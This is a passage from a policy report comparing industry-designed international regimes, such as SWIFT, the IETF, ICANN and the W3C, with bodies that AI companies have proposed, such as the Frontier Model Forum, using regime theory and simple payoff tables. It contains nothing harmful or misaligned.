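# International regimes designed by the firms they govern, and what they suggest for bodies proposed by AI companies

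## What counts as an industry-designed international regime

An industry-designed international regime is a set of international rules, with or without an organisation to run them, whose first design came mainly from the firms they govern. One example is SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks in different countries. Banks founded it, own it and write its message formats. Much of the law on who pays for a lost cargo began the same way, in meetings of shipowners, merchants and insurers.

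In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and companies have since proposed more ambitious bodies. Three years is too short to show how such bodies turn out, but older industry-designed regimes have records of decades or, in shipping, centuries. Some won acceptance well beyond their founders and gained the power to punish firms that broke their rules, while others mainly protected the firms that set them up.

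### Regimes and private authority

Political scientists developed the concept of a regime for relations between states. The standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of international affairs. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific actions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

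The internet's domain name system has all four elements of a regime. Its principle is that the internet works as one network only if a name leads to the same place from everywhere. Its norm is that whoever runs part of the directory has a duty to everyone else to keep its entries accurate. Its rules cover who may register a name and how a trademark owner can dispute the registration. Its procedures cover decisions such as whether to add new endings alongside .com.

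For Krasner, principles and norms define a regime. Its rules and procedures can change while it remains the same regime, but if its norms are abandoned, it has been replaced or has ended. A body founded by firms can therefore become a different regime while keeping its name and offices, for example if its norm shifts from "any firm's equipment should work with any other's" to "members' equipment should work together".

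A regime must also last longer than a single bargain. Krasner contrasts regimes with one-off agreements, and adds that people inside a regime must act on more than short-run interest. This second condition fits industry-designed regimes poorly, because many of them deal in technical compatibility. A bank that formats its messages the way every other bank does is serving only its short-run interest. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, an essay from the same collection, omits the condition. For Stein, a regime exists where actors give up independent decisions for joint ones, even if there is no principle behind it; his example of an unprincipled regime is OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Stein's definition therefore fits industry-designed regimes better.

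Susan Strange, a third contributor, thought the concept of regimes was harmful. In the passage that Krasner quotes, she argued that such arrangements break down as soon as the participants' bargaining power or their view of their own interests shifts, so talk of regimes distracts from the underlying power. The objection is a strong one for a regime of firms. If a standards body writes down what its largest member was going to do anyway, its rules don't account for that member's behavior. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a founding firm obeyed a rule to its own disadvantage.

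Firms have no general right to make rules for anyone, so a regime of firms also needs private authority, which is the ability of a non-state body to make rules that others treat as binding. The idea owes much to *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Haufler, Porter and Cutler, 1999), a book on firms that cooperate across borders to set rules for themselves and others. On their account, a body has authority when it has the power to decide in a given area and others regard its use of that power as legitimate. A private body may gain this authority through recognised expertise or long practice, or because states openly or tacitly grant it power.

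They also proposed three checks: those subject to the rules should accept them as legitimate and mostly comply with them, and governments or international organisations should have empowered the body that makes the rules, explicitly or implicitly. Cowles (2001), in *Who Writes the Rules of E-Commerce?*, applied these checks to the Global Business Dialogue on e-commerce (GBDe), which leading e-commerce companies set up at the end of the 1990s. The GBDe had expertise, and both the US government and the European Commission had encouraged companies to work out their own solutions. Even so, consumer groups found its proposals on data privacy inadequate, and Cowles saw no sign yet that the member companies were following their own code closely.

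Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* makes the distinction most important to this report, between authority that states delegate to private bodies and "entrepreneurial" authority, which private bodies build by writing rules and persuading others to adopt them. Green found that delegation has played a small but steady part in environmental treaties over fifty years, mostly in implementing them.

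Green's fullest example of entrepreneurial authority is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for counting a whole company's emissions. Two non-governmental organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council on Sustainable Development, published it in 2001 after long consultation with firms and agencies. Nobody monitors compliance or punishes breaches, yet Green (2010), in *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, counted some 25 major reporting programmes that used it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which had wanted its own standard, negotiated for about five years and then adopted an almost identical text. Green argues that states did not set a standard themselves because they disagreed about emissions trading, and that the climate treaty's secretariat had neither the mandate nor the staff to do the work.

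Entrepreneurial authority can meet the requirement that governments empower a body, even though no government delegated anything, because the empowerment can be implicit. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave the Protocol substantial support by helping to fund it and using it in its own voluntary programme. Daugirdas (2026), in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, goes further and argues that private bodies take part in global governance only while states let them. She draws on the political scientist Walter Mattli for the history of international accounting standards. Professional associations from ten countries set up the body that wrote the standards, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted them. Critics strongly objected to a private body having so much influence, and states responded by placing a Monitoring Board of their own over it. The body's authority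 began as entrepreneurial and became partly public, so Green's two labels may describe stages in a body's life better than types of body.

### Two kinds of rule

How much authority a body needs depends on what its rules require of firms. A coordination rule, such as a shared message format, is one that firms want to follow as long as others do. A restraint rule benefits all firms if all obey it, but each firm gains by breaking it. Two examples with invented earnings show how much these rules differ.

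| Rule | What the two firms do | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Both use standard A | 3 | 3 |
| Coordination | Both use standard B | 2 | 2 |
| Coordination | They use different standards | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint | Both test for safety | 3 | 3 |
| Restraint | Neither tests | 1 | 1 |
| Restraint | Only Firm 1 tests | 0 | 4 |
| Restraint | Only Firm 2 tests | 4 | 0 |

Once both firms use standard A, a firm that switches to standard B immediately sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, so the rule needs no inspectors or fines. The firms do need a shared expectation. If a firm thinks the other will choose A with probability q, it expects 3q from choosing A and 2(1 − q) from choosing B, so A is the better choice once q passes two fifths. A credible announcement can raise q above that threshold. Both firms can also get stuck on B, since neither gains by moving to A alone.

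Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing, a term he reserves for cases where defecting immediately harms the defector, without anyone having to retaliate.

In most real disputes over standards, the firms also disagree about which standard is best. Suppose standard A is Firm 1's technology. Firm 1 earns 3 and Firm 2 earns 2 under A, and the amounts are reversed under B. Both firms still prefer either standard to none, and whichever one is chosen will hold without enforcement. But the firm whose standard is chosen earns 1 more than the other in every round, which is enough reason for both to compete for seats on the drafting committee.

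Safety testing, by contrast, is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other firm tests, a firm earns 4 by skipping the test and 3 by testing. If the other firm skips, a firm earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping earns 1 more in both cases, so both firms skip and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested.

Now suppose a regime has probability p of detecting a firm that skips, and charges it a penalty F if it does. Skipping brings the firm an extra 1 and an expected penalty of p × F, so the firm gains by skipping whenever p × F is below 1. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be above 4 to deter skipping, which is more than a firm can earn in the whole round even by cheating. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be above 10. Few trade associations can collect fines that large, which is why the power to shut a firm out of something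 it needs matters so much in the history of these regimes.

Firms can also cooperate without penalties if they deal with each other repeatedly and each expects the others to answer cheating with cheating. Stein doubted that this would work for states, because a state can disappear and the stakes are often too high for any state to risk cooperating first. His first reason applies even more to firms, which disappear more often than states.

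### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

The payoff table for two firms deciding whether to test for safety also describes a cartel. "Test for safety" can be replaced with "keep the price high" without changing any of the numbers, and Stein notes that one economist renamed the prisoner's dilemma the "cartel's dilemma". The two cases differ in how they affect people the table leaves out. Customers and the public are safer when both firms test, but customers pay more when both firms keep prices high.

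Cartels differ from industry-designed regimes in their purpose, which is to divide markets, limit output or fix prices. They also have written rules and a governing structure, so these features do not distinguish them from regimes. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) studied the contracts of 898 legal Finnish cartels and found that those that set production quotas had more clauses on governance than the rest. Some regimes have had a cartel inside them, though. National telephone monopolies used the same international committees to agree on technical standards and on how to split the revenue from international calls.

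Firms that lobby are trying to influence rules that someone else will make. Lobbying becomes regime design when the firms' own text becomes the rule. The GBDe was a borderline case, since its companies tried both to regulate themselves and to influence government policy on online trade.

A regime counts as industry-designed if industry drafted its rules, even if states later adopted them. Rules that shipowners and merchants drafted and diplomats afterwards signed count, but a treaty that diplomats wrote after consulting industry does not. An industry-designed regime can therefore have states as its members, as treaty organisations do. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, uses the term "international institution" for treaty secretariats, looser groupings such as the G7, and formal organisations that states found by charter, and governments hold the seats in all of them.

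Purely national self-regulators come closest in substance. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a company must belong to the Institute to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. In finance, Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such bodies show that an industry can enforce rules that restrain its own members, but they do so with the help of one government that has jurisdiction over every member, which an international regime lacks.

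Discussions of AI often mix these categories. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several cases of industry self-regulation: the Frontier Model Forum, the scaling policies in which single companies promise safeguards for more capable models, the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, and voluntary use of a US government risk framework. Of these, only the Forum is a body that several firms designed for themselves. Its four founders are all American, so it is international mainly in that their products are used in other countries.

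### The cases

| Case | Year | Who drafted the rules | What the rules govern | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register (ship classification) | 1760 | London insurers, merchants and shipowners | Construction and condition of ships | Private society that inspects ships for a fee |
| International Telegraph Union | 1865 | Telegraph administrations of European states | Links between national networks, and charges | Treaty organisation, later with technical committees |
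| Hague Rules (shipping) | 1921 | Shipowners, cargo owners, insurers, bankers and maritime lawyers | What a carrier owes for lost or damaged cargo | Model contract terms, then a treaty in 1924 |
| International accounting standards | 1973 | Accounting associations from ten countries | Companies' financial reports | Private body, later with a state-controlled Monitoring Board |
| SWIFT | 1973 | Banks | Messages between banks | Cooperative company that its users own |
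| Internet Engineering Task Force | 1986 | Researchers and engineers, many with US government funding | Technical standards of the internet | Open body without formal membership |
| ICANN | 1998 | US officials, engineers and firms | Domain names and addresses | Californian non-profit corporation |
| GBDe | 1999 | E-commerce companies | Privacy, consumer confidence and other questions of online trade | Forum of company leaders |
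| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 2001 | Two non-governmental organisations, with firms and agencies | Companies' emissions accounts | Voluntary standard |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Four AI companies | Safety practices for frontier models | Non-profit industry body |

SWIFT comes closest to a pure case, because the banks that designed its rules were the ones that had to use them. Several of the others fit the definition less well, some much less. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, owes as much to the US government as to any company. Officials set its terms in a 1998 policy paper, and engineers who had been running the address system shaped much of the substance, while firms pressed for what they wanted. Hadfield and Freedman describe ICANN as still managing names under delegation from the US government, but the contract delegating that role ended in 2016.

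The Internet Engineering Task Force grew out of publicly funded research, and people participate as individuals even when a company pays their salary. Telecommunications is harder to classify because the "firms" that ran the telegraph, and later the telephone, were in most countries state departments or monopolies. They sold a service and guarded their revenue as firms do, but they also voted on treaties. They are therefore good evidence of what incumbents do with rules, but poor evidence of how private bodies win authority from states.

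The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a private regime but not entirely an industry one. *On Private Governance*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that private governance of AI need not mean governance by the AI industry, and that it should include a much wider range of people. A standard that academics and charities wrote for AI companies could have private authority without being an industry-designed regime.

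### Why firms build regimes

Shared rules save companies money. A company that wanted to report its emissions could use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol instead of inventing and defending its own method. Green found that companies also adopted the protocol to prepare early for regulation that many of them thought inevitable, and to gain a reputation as leaders on climate.

Firms that expect regulation can also try to make it unnecessary. In *The Resilience of Private Authority in Times of Crisis*, Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023) think that producing voluntary standards fast enough to pre-empt public rule-makers is central to how private rule-making bodies hold their position. For AI, Hadfield and Freedman worry that self-regulation could weaken political support for binding law while giving only an appearance of accountability. It can be hard for outsiders to tell for years whether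 a company is preparing for a law or trying to prevent one, since it would be writing standards in either case.

Limiting liability is a more concrete motive. Standard shipping terms let a carrier know in advance the most it could owe for a lost package. Protection from lawsuits can also reward firms for joining. Under an Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe, an AI developer that submits to a licensed private verifier would gain a presumption that it took reasonable care, which a plaintiff would have to rebut.

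Sometimes firms want restraint because one firm's disaster will ruin them all. American nuclear operators were in this position after Three Mile Island, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes frontier AI companies as being in a similar one, because a single rare catastrophe could destroy their shared reputation. This is the most hopeful of the motives because it gives each firm a reason to want the others inspected, though each is still tempted to avoid inspection itself.

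Rules can also burden rivals. A self-regulating body can set the conditions of membership and limit competition from outsiders. Delimatsis and colleagues observe that these outsiders may fail to qualify or may simply threaten the incumbents' profits. Intent is hard to infer from a rule, because it can burden small firms more even if everyone on the committee cares only about safety. A $1 million safety test, for example, costs 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $10 million and 0.1% for one that earns $1 billion. Whether a rule entrenches its founders therefore depends on whether its public benefit matches the burden.

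Even the people involved can disagree about motive. When ISO insisted on its own emissions standard, two participants told Green that the oil and gas industry was behind it, while a third attributed it to ISO's own way of thinking.

### The missing failures

Most well-known regimes are ones that survived. People write about SWIFT because banks still use it, while failed attempts leave few documents and get little attention from historians. Anyone who studies only the survivors will find that they share certain features and may credit those features for their success, even if the failed attempts had them too.

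Hadfield and Freedman conclude that "every durable precedent" pairs private expertise with public authority, and they recommend licensed private verifiers for AI on that model (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes it). They may well be right that the state is needed, but durable precedents alone can't show it. One would also have to know how many bodies with state backing collapsed and how many without it lasted. Delimatsis and colleagues' argument that private rule-makers come through crises stronger has a similar weakness, because its evidence comes from finance and manufacturing, which private bodies already dominate. They present their examples as illustrations of a theory that others have yet to test.

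Green is more careful than most, but her study still shows how easily failures get overlooked. She counted seven emissions trading schemes in operation, one of which used the Protocol. A footnote mentions 26 more that were defunct or still being planned. She had sound reasons to leave them out, as many of the defunct ones predated the Protocol. Another footnote describes a rival method for companies that the UN Environment Programme released in 2000 and hardly anyone adopted. One of its creators told Green that it was never meant for the same users, but she suspected that it had simply failed. People probably often describe their failed attempts this way.

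The GBDe is included among the cases because it had many of the biggest companies in its field and a sympathetic hearing in Washington and Brussels, yet legislatures, above all the European Union's, eventually wrote the binding rules on online shoppers' privacy.

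## Rules that firms follow because others do: internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had a worse start than the GBDe, the e-commerce companies' forum, but did far better. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States actively opposed adopting the internet's protocols. Equipment makers and network operators in every country now follow the IETF's documents, although it has no power to make them do so.

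### How the IETF makes a standard

A protocol is a set of rules that lets computers from different makers exchange data. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the procedure that the IETF still largely follows to standardise protocols. A replacement was close in July 2026, when the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation* page listed the new text as in working group last call.

An engineer first posts an Internet-Draft, which has no formal status. It lapses after six months unless someone revises it, and under Bradner's rules, suppliers must not claim that a product complies with one. A working group, a committee that anybody can join by subscribing to its mailing list, then debates and revises the draft. When the chair judges that the group agrees, the chair issues a "last call" for objections within the group and passes the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group,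 about twenty experienced participants who oversee all the working groups. The steering group checks the draft's quality and issues a second last call to the whole IETF, open to comments from anyone for at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group. If the steering group approves the draft, an editor publishes it in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Anyone who thinks that a group ignored a technical problem can appeal.

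Under the 1996 rules, a newly published standard was only "proposed." To reach the next level, it needed at least two independent implementations, built from different code, that worked with each other, and the working group had to remove any feature that lacked them. The IETF cut its three levels to two in 2011, and many protocols in everyday use have never left the first. Still, the test is easy to run and hard to fake, because it only checks whether programs work together. Most proposals fail before reaching it. Ganglmair and Simcoe estimated that 60 percent of IETF proposals contain a publishable idea but only a third of those survive review, so about one proposal in five succeeds.

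### Rough consensus

In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's senior architects, told an IETF meeting that the group rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". The historian Andrew Russell, in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treats the phrase as a statement of political as well as technical values.

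The IETF couldn't easily hold votes, because it has no members and so no list of voters. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a chair should look for unanswered technical objections, not count supporters. The group must consider each objection and explain its decision, but it need not do what the objector wants.

Resnick gives two examples. In the first, a hundred participants support a protocol, but a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts have settled on a well-known algorithm, after answering a colleague who prefers one that runs especially well on his own hardware. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, mostly from his own company, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for a new reason and gets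 none, so the chair may still declare rough consensus against all hundred. Chairs also ask each side to hum at meetings because reasons matter more than numbers. The hum helps the chair decide where to start the discussion, and it is harder to mistake for a count than a show of hands.

Resnick also disallows horse-trading, in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals so that both go into the standard. This matters for firms, which routinely trade favours elsewhere. The rule against counting heads stops a large company from winning simply by sending more people, but the company keeps its other advantages. A firm with forty engineers can answer more objections than a university with one. Chairs usually have employers too, as did Resnick, who worked for Qualcomm, the chip maker.

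This is partly an ideal. Resnick complains that chairs increasingly treated hums as votes, and his document is only informational, so it binds nobody. A reviewer of his draft objected in 2013 that it was changing IETF practice while appearing to describe it, since under the older guidelines the group's "dominant view" should prevail.

### Why firms comply

Bradner describes the internet as running on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols. The IETF cannot fine a company, and it cannot expel one because no company belongs to it. But a router that handles addresses in a nonstandard way can't reach the rest of the internet, and hardly anyone would buy it. Internet protocols are coordination rules of the kind in the payoff table above, where a firm that switches alone immediately loses.

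Getting firms to adopt the same standard is harder than keeping them on it. The economist Timothy Simcoe, in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), starts from the point that network effects, the gains from using what others use, make a standard self-enforcing once it has spread. Before then, each firm has reason to wait and see what the others pick. An IETF endorsement gives them all something to converge on. Jon Postel, who edited the RFCs for decades, said that nobody has to do what a standard covers, but those who do must do it exactly as the standard specifies.

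There is some indirect evidence that endorsement matters. Simcoe cites earlier work with Marc Rysman, in which patents received more citations after their owners disclosed them to a standards body. But firms may have chosen to disclose patents whose technology was already catching on.

### TCP/IP against OSI

The internet's protocols had to beat a rival with much better credentials. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces both to a group of researchers who in 1975 proposed a common design for computer networks to the international committee of telephone engineers. The committee rejected it as too risky. Vint Cerf, the group's first chairman, resigned and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. There he and Robert Kahn directed the development of TCP/IP, the protocols that split data into packets, address them and reassemble them on arrival, working only with a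 small community of ARPA contractors.

Many of the researchers Cerf left behind joined Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a project that representatives of the British computer industry proposed to ISO in 1977. Of the two, OSI was much closer to an industry-designed regime. Its backers wanted a common standard so that they could compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Those incumbents also took part, and according to one American delegate, IBM's representatives skilfully played the others off against each other. Computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance, as for a phone call. The committees included both options, which made the standard larger and more complicated.

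Governments nevertheless supported OSI. The European Economic Community invested heavily in it. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted the advice. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to require OSI in all the computers they bought after August 1990.

By the mid-1990s OSI had lost to TCP/IP. Its committees had argued over details as small as the difference between "will comply" and "should comply", and products came slowly. Companies also had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, while anyone could implement TCP/IP for free. ARPA had paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, so many buyers already had it. Noel Chiappa, an engineer of the period, thinks Russell writes too much about the committees. In a mailing-list reply to the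 article, Chiappa (2013) called TCP/IP's head start "a Big Deal", because people want to join the network on which they can already reach the most others. A purchasing order can persuade buyers that everyone will use OSI some day, but thousands of machines already connected through TCP/IP are better evidence of what others will use.

The US government backed both sides, so TCP/IP's success over OSI was not a clear case of the market beating the state. It recommended OSI, but it had funded TCP/IP for years, and the money turned out to matter more. On 1 January 1983 ARPA also stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. The supposedly voluntary standard therefore owed its first large group of users to a government that controlled access to the network.

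TCP/IP's designers also had fewer people to please. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message from Andrew Sullivan, who summarises a later book by Russell as arguing that OSI was in an important sense the more open project, because the internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. Russell's article makes a related claim, that OSI collapsed because anyone with an interest could join and nobody could reconcile what they all wanted. This suggests that wide participation is not enough to make a standards body work. The IETF later became just as open, but by then the core protocols existed and newcomers had to build on them.

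Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) insisted on their procedure. In July 1992 several internet leaders recommended that the community consider an OSI protocol to fix a looming shortage of addresses. Hundreds of engineers protested and replaced their leaders. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against anything from OSI. In a 2013 reply to Russell's article, Dave Crocker, who sat on the steering group at the time, called this a gross mischaracterisation. He wrote that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning, and that engineers were angry at a board for picking it before the community finished comparing the candidates. Crocker was closer to the events than Russell, but he was also a party to them. After the revolt, the IETF had a nominating committee choose its leaders, and it draws the committee's voting members by lot from volunteers who regularly attend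 meetings.

### What commercial interests did to the pace

As the internet became commercially valuable, the share of IETF participants from private-sector organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001. Simcoe examined whether this slowed the committees down.

For the 2010 manuscript of the article, Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that had been revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by the share of email addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". Commercially valuable topics may also be technically harder, which could itself cause delays, so he used the groups' informational and experimental documents as a control. These go through the same review as standards but carry no endorsement, so a firm gains little by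 blocking one. If a higher share of company addresses delays standards but not these documents, the likely cause is a fight over whose technology becomes the standard.

Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The share rose by about 30 points over the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months. The average standard in the data took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared only documents from the same working group. Because authors might have moved contested drafts off the standards track, he also used the wording of each first draft to infer whether its authors had intended it for that track, and the estimate rose to 12.3 days.

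The pattern of delays fits this explanation. The delay was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were launching new products, and smaller for the lower-level protocols that were already settled. Standards with authors from universities or non-profits took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to bargain with, since they can't license patents or make concessions in another committee.

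The study has weaknesses, most of which Simcoe acknowledges. The main estimates leave out drafts that expired, about 40 percent of the total, and rely on the assumption that nobody fights over informational documents. Simcoe measured how long standards took but not how good they were. In his model, some waiting is useful because the proposals keep improving, and delay becomes excessive only when the winner gains something private and can't fully compensate the losers. Some of those eight months may have gone into improving the standards.

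Still, firms could tolerate delay where they all wanted some common standard. Instant messaging was harder, because a company with many users may prefer that rivals can't reach those users. Microsoft and AOL brought competing proposals to the IETF, which eventually published two families of messaging standards. Two decades later, most people still can't send a message from one big messaging service to another.

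### When the adopter pays and others gain

The address shortage that set off the 1992 revolt led to a new version of the Internet Protocol, IPv6. The old version, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central pool of unused ones ran out in 2011. IPv6 allows vastly more, but the two versions aren't directly compatible. A network that adopts IPv6 must keep running and paying for IPv4 too until nearly everyone else has moved. Most of the benefit goes to others, especially newcomers who can't get IPv4 addresses. Established networks could also put off the problem for years with cheaper equipment that lets many devices share one address.

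Adoption of IPv6 was slow. It carried about 1 percent of internet traffic in 2013, some seventeen years after it was defined, according to Russell's timeline. During 2025, between 40 and 50 percent of Google's users reached its services over IPv6, though this figure counts users rather than traffic, so the two are only roughly comparable. Some mobile operators, notably Reliance Jio in India, adopted IPv6 early because they lacked IPv4 addresses for the millions of phones they were adding. France's telecoms regulator made IPv6 a condition of its main 5G licences. An IETF document was enough to bring about adoption where the adopter gained directly, but elsewhere somebody had to change the incentives.

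Secure routing has a similar problem. The networks that make up the internet tell each other which addresses they can deliver to, and for most of the internet's history they accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube in Pakistan, announced that YouTube's addresses were on its own network. The announcement spread abroad, and most of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

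Under the IETF's remedy, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce them, and other networks drop announcements that contradict the record. Each step does little without the other. A network that checks mostly protects strangers, although its own customers benefit too. In this respect, checking resembles the safety testing in the first section's restraint example more than it resembles a message format.

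Even so, signed records covered more than half of IPv4 routes by May 2024. This was largely due to big carriers, starting with AT&T in 2019, which began dropping announcements that contradicted the signed records. Because these carriers handled a large share of the world's traffic, a network whose announcements contradicted its own records lost some of its connections, a penalty that the IETF could not impose. The US communications regulator added pressure in 2024, when it proposed that large broadband providers report on their routing security. By contrast, almost nobody uses BGPsec, a more thorough IETF standard from 2017, which signs every step of a route but protects it only if every network along the way takes part.

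### Copy protection and the capture of HTML

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994 to standardise the web's formats, differs from the IETF in having member organisations, which pay dues and can vote. In 2017 they voted on Encrypted Media Extensions, an interface through which a browser passes protected video to a separate decryption program. Film studios and streaming services wanted it, and browser makers had already built it in.

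The W3C's standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers was useful as a coordination rule because a streaming service could write one player for every browser. Opponents worried about people who had no part in the agreement. American law can punish anyone who breaks copy protection, even for a lawful purpose, so a security researcher who examined the decryption program, or someone adapting a video for a disabled viewer, risked a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed that members promise not to bring such suits. The W3C declined to require the promise, and Berners-Lee approved the standard in July. The foundation appealed to the members, who voted 108 to 57 to publish it, with 20 abstentions. The foundation resigned when the W3C published the standard in September.

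The members agreed on the interface but would not give up the right to sue, because some of them would have lost something by doing so. Rejecting the interface would have changed little in practice, since the browsers already had the feature. The W3C's one piece of leverage was its endorsement, which it could have withheld until its members promised not to sue. It chose not to, and nobody can say whether the companies would have made that promise to get the endorsement.

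The dispute over HTML, the language of web pages, showed the same weakness. In 2004 the W3C was developing a stricter successor that would have been incompatible with existing pages, and it turned down a proposal to extend HTML itself. Apple, Mozilla and Opera then formed the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to extend HTML themselves. The W3C resumed work on HTML in 2007, but the two bodies later published diverging versions, and browser makers followed the WHATWG's. In May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version. The WHATWG now maintains the standard, and the W3C reviews and endorses snapshots of it.

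Four companies steer the WHATWG: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Anyone can propose a change without paying dues, which makes it more open than the W3C in that respect. But a new feature normally needs the support of at least two browser makers, and only three major browser engines remain since Microsoft adopted Google's in 2020. Standards therefore depend more on what browser makers implement than on broad agreement. Users have benefited, because pages work more consistently across browsers than they did in the 1990s, so it would be too simple to call the arrangement entrenchment. However, a proposal that would help users but cost browser makers money cannot advance unless one of them takes it up.

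### Interfaces and safety rules

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that voluntary standards should have a large role in governing AI, and they cite internet standards as one of the successes that justify this. They concede that such standards are not binding and that industry can capture the bodies that write them, but they think careful design and government support can manage both problems.

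The internet's record supports the bodies AI companies propose for setting interface standards, such as the protocols that let AI agents work with one another. A body with no sanctions, whose participants mostly work for competing companies, has kept the world's networks compatible for four decades. But its method depends on rules that enforce themselves, as compatibility standards do, because a router that ignores the Internet Protocol doesn't work. Simcoe studied these standards partly for that reason, since it spared him the problems of monitoring and punishment that arise when people share a resource they can use up. Safety tests don't enforce themselves in this way, because an AI model whose developer skipped one may still work well, and its customers may have no way to tell.

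## Legitimacy: how ICANN sought acceptance

Unlike the Internet Protocol, which everyone can use at once, a given domain name can go to only one applicant. Since 1998, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has decided who gets a name, which new endings may join .com, and who may charge for them. A losing applicant lacks the immediate self-interest in complying that keeps a router maker on an IETF standard.

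Parties that lose ICANN decisions stay in its system because nearly all computers look up names through the same master directory, the root. Entrepreneurs set up rival directories from 1996, but few people could reach the names in them. People would coordinate on a single root whoever ran it, so its worldwide use is weak evidence that they accept ICANN.

### Acceptance and the reasons for it

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, defines legitimacy as "the acceptance and justification of shared rule by a community". Acceptance means that those affected by a body accept its right to make its rules, which a researcher can check by asking people or watching what they do. Justification means the reasons that could support that acceptance, which have to be judged by argument. People may accept a body because they know little about it, or ignore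 one that is fair and competent.

Obedience doesn't prove acceptance, since people also obey out of fear or self-interest. Bernstein uses a stricter test from the lawyer Daniel Bodansky, which requires those affected to be willing to accept the body's decisions in place of their own judgement. A company that judges each ruling for itself and follows only the ones it likes does not accept the body's authority.

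Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, calls acceptance pragmatic when it rests on self-interest, moral when it rests on approval, and cognitive when people take the body for granted. A company that sells domain names may accept ICANN because its licence to sell them is valuable, while an engineer may approve of ICANN's open meetings. Most internet users have never heard of ICANN and have never imagined domain names working any other way.

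Political scientists developed the usual justifications for a governing body's authority in debates about the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output works, whether outsiders can see into it, and whether the people it affects are heard.

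Scholars dispute how far one kind of legitimacy can make up for another. Scharpf thought good results could compensate for a lot. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, recount his argument that every advanced democracy already leaves central banking, criminal prosecution and much technical administration to officials who are insulated from voters. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, considers good process indispensable but no substitute for participation or results.

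Bernstein distrusts any fixed list of criteria for legitimacy, because what people demand of a body varies with the field and with who is affected. Private environmental schemes, he notes, face stricter democratic demands than treaties do. *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) looks at such schemes, including those that certify timber, and describes three phases through which firms and activists might come to accept shared rules as appropriate. But a timber company can leave a scheme or join a competing one, so its decision to stay is some evidence that it accepts the rules. Because ICANN has no competitor, those it governs have to show what they think of it in other ways.

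### A plan without the root

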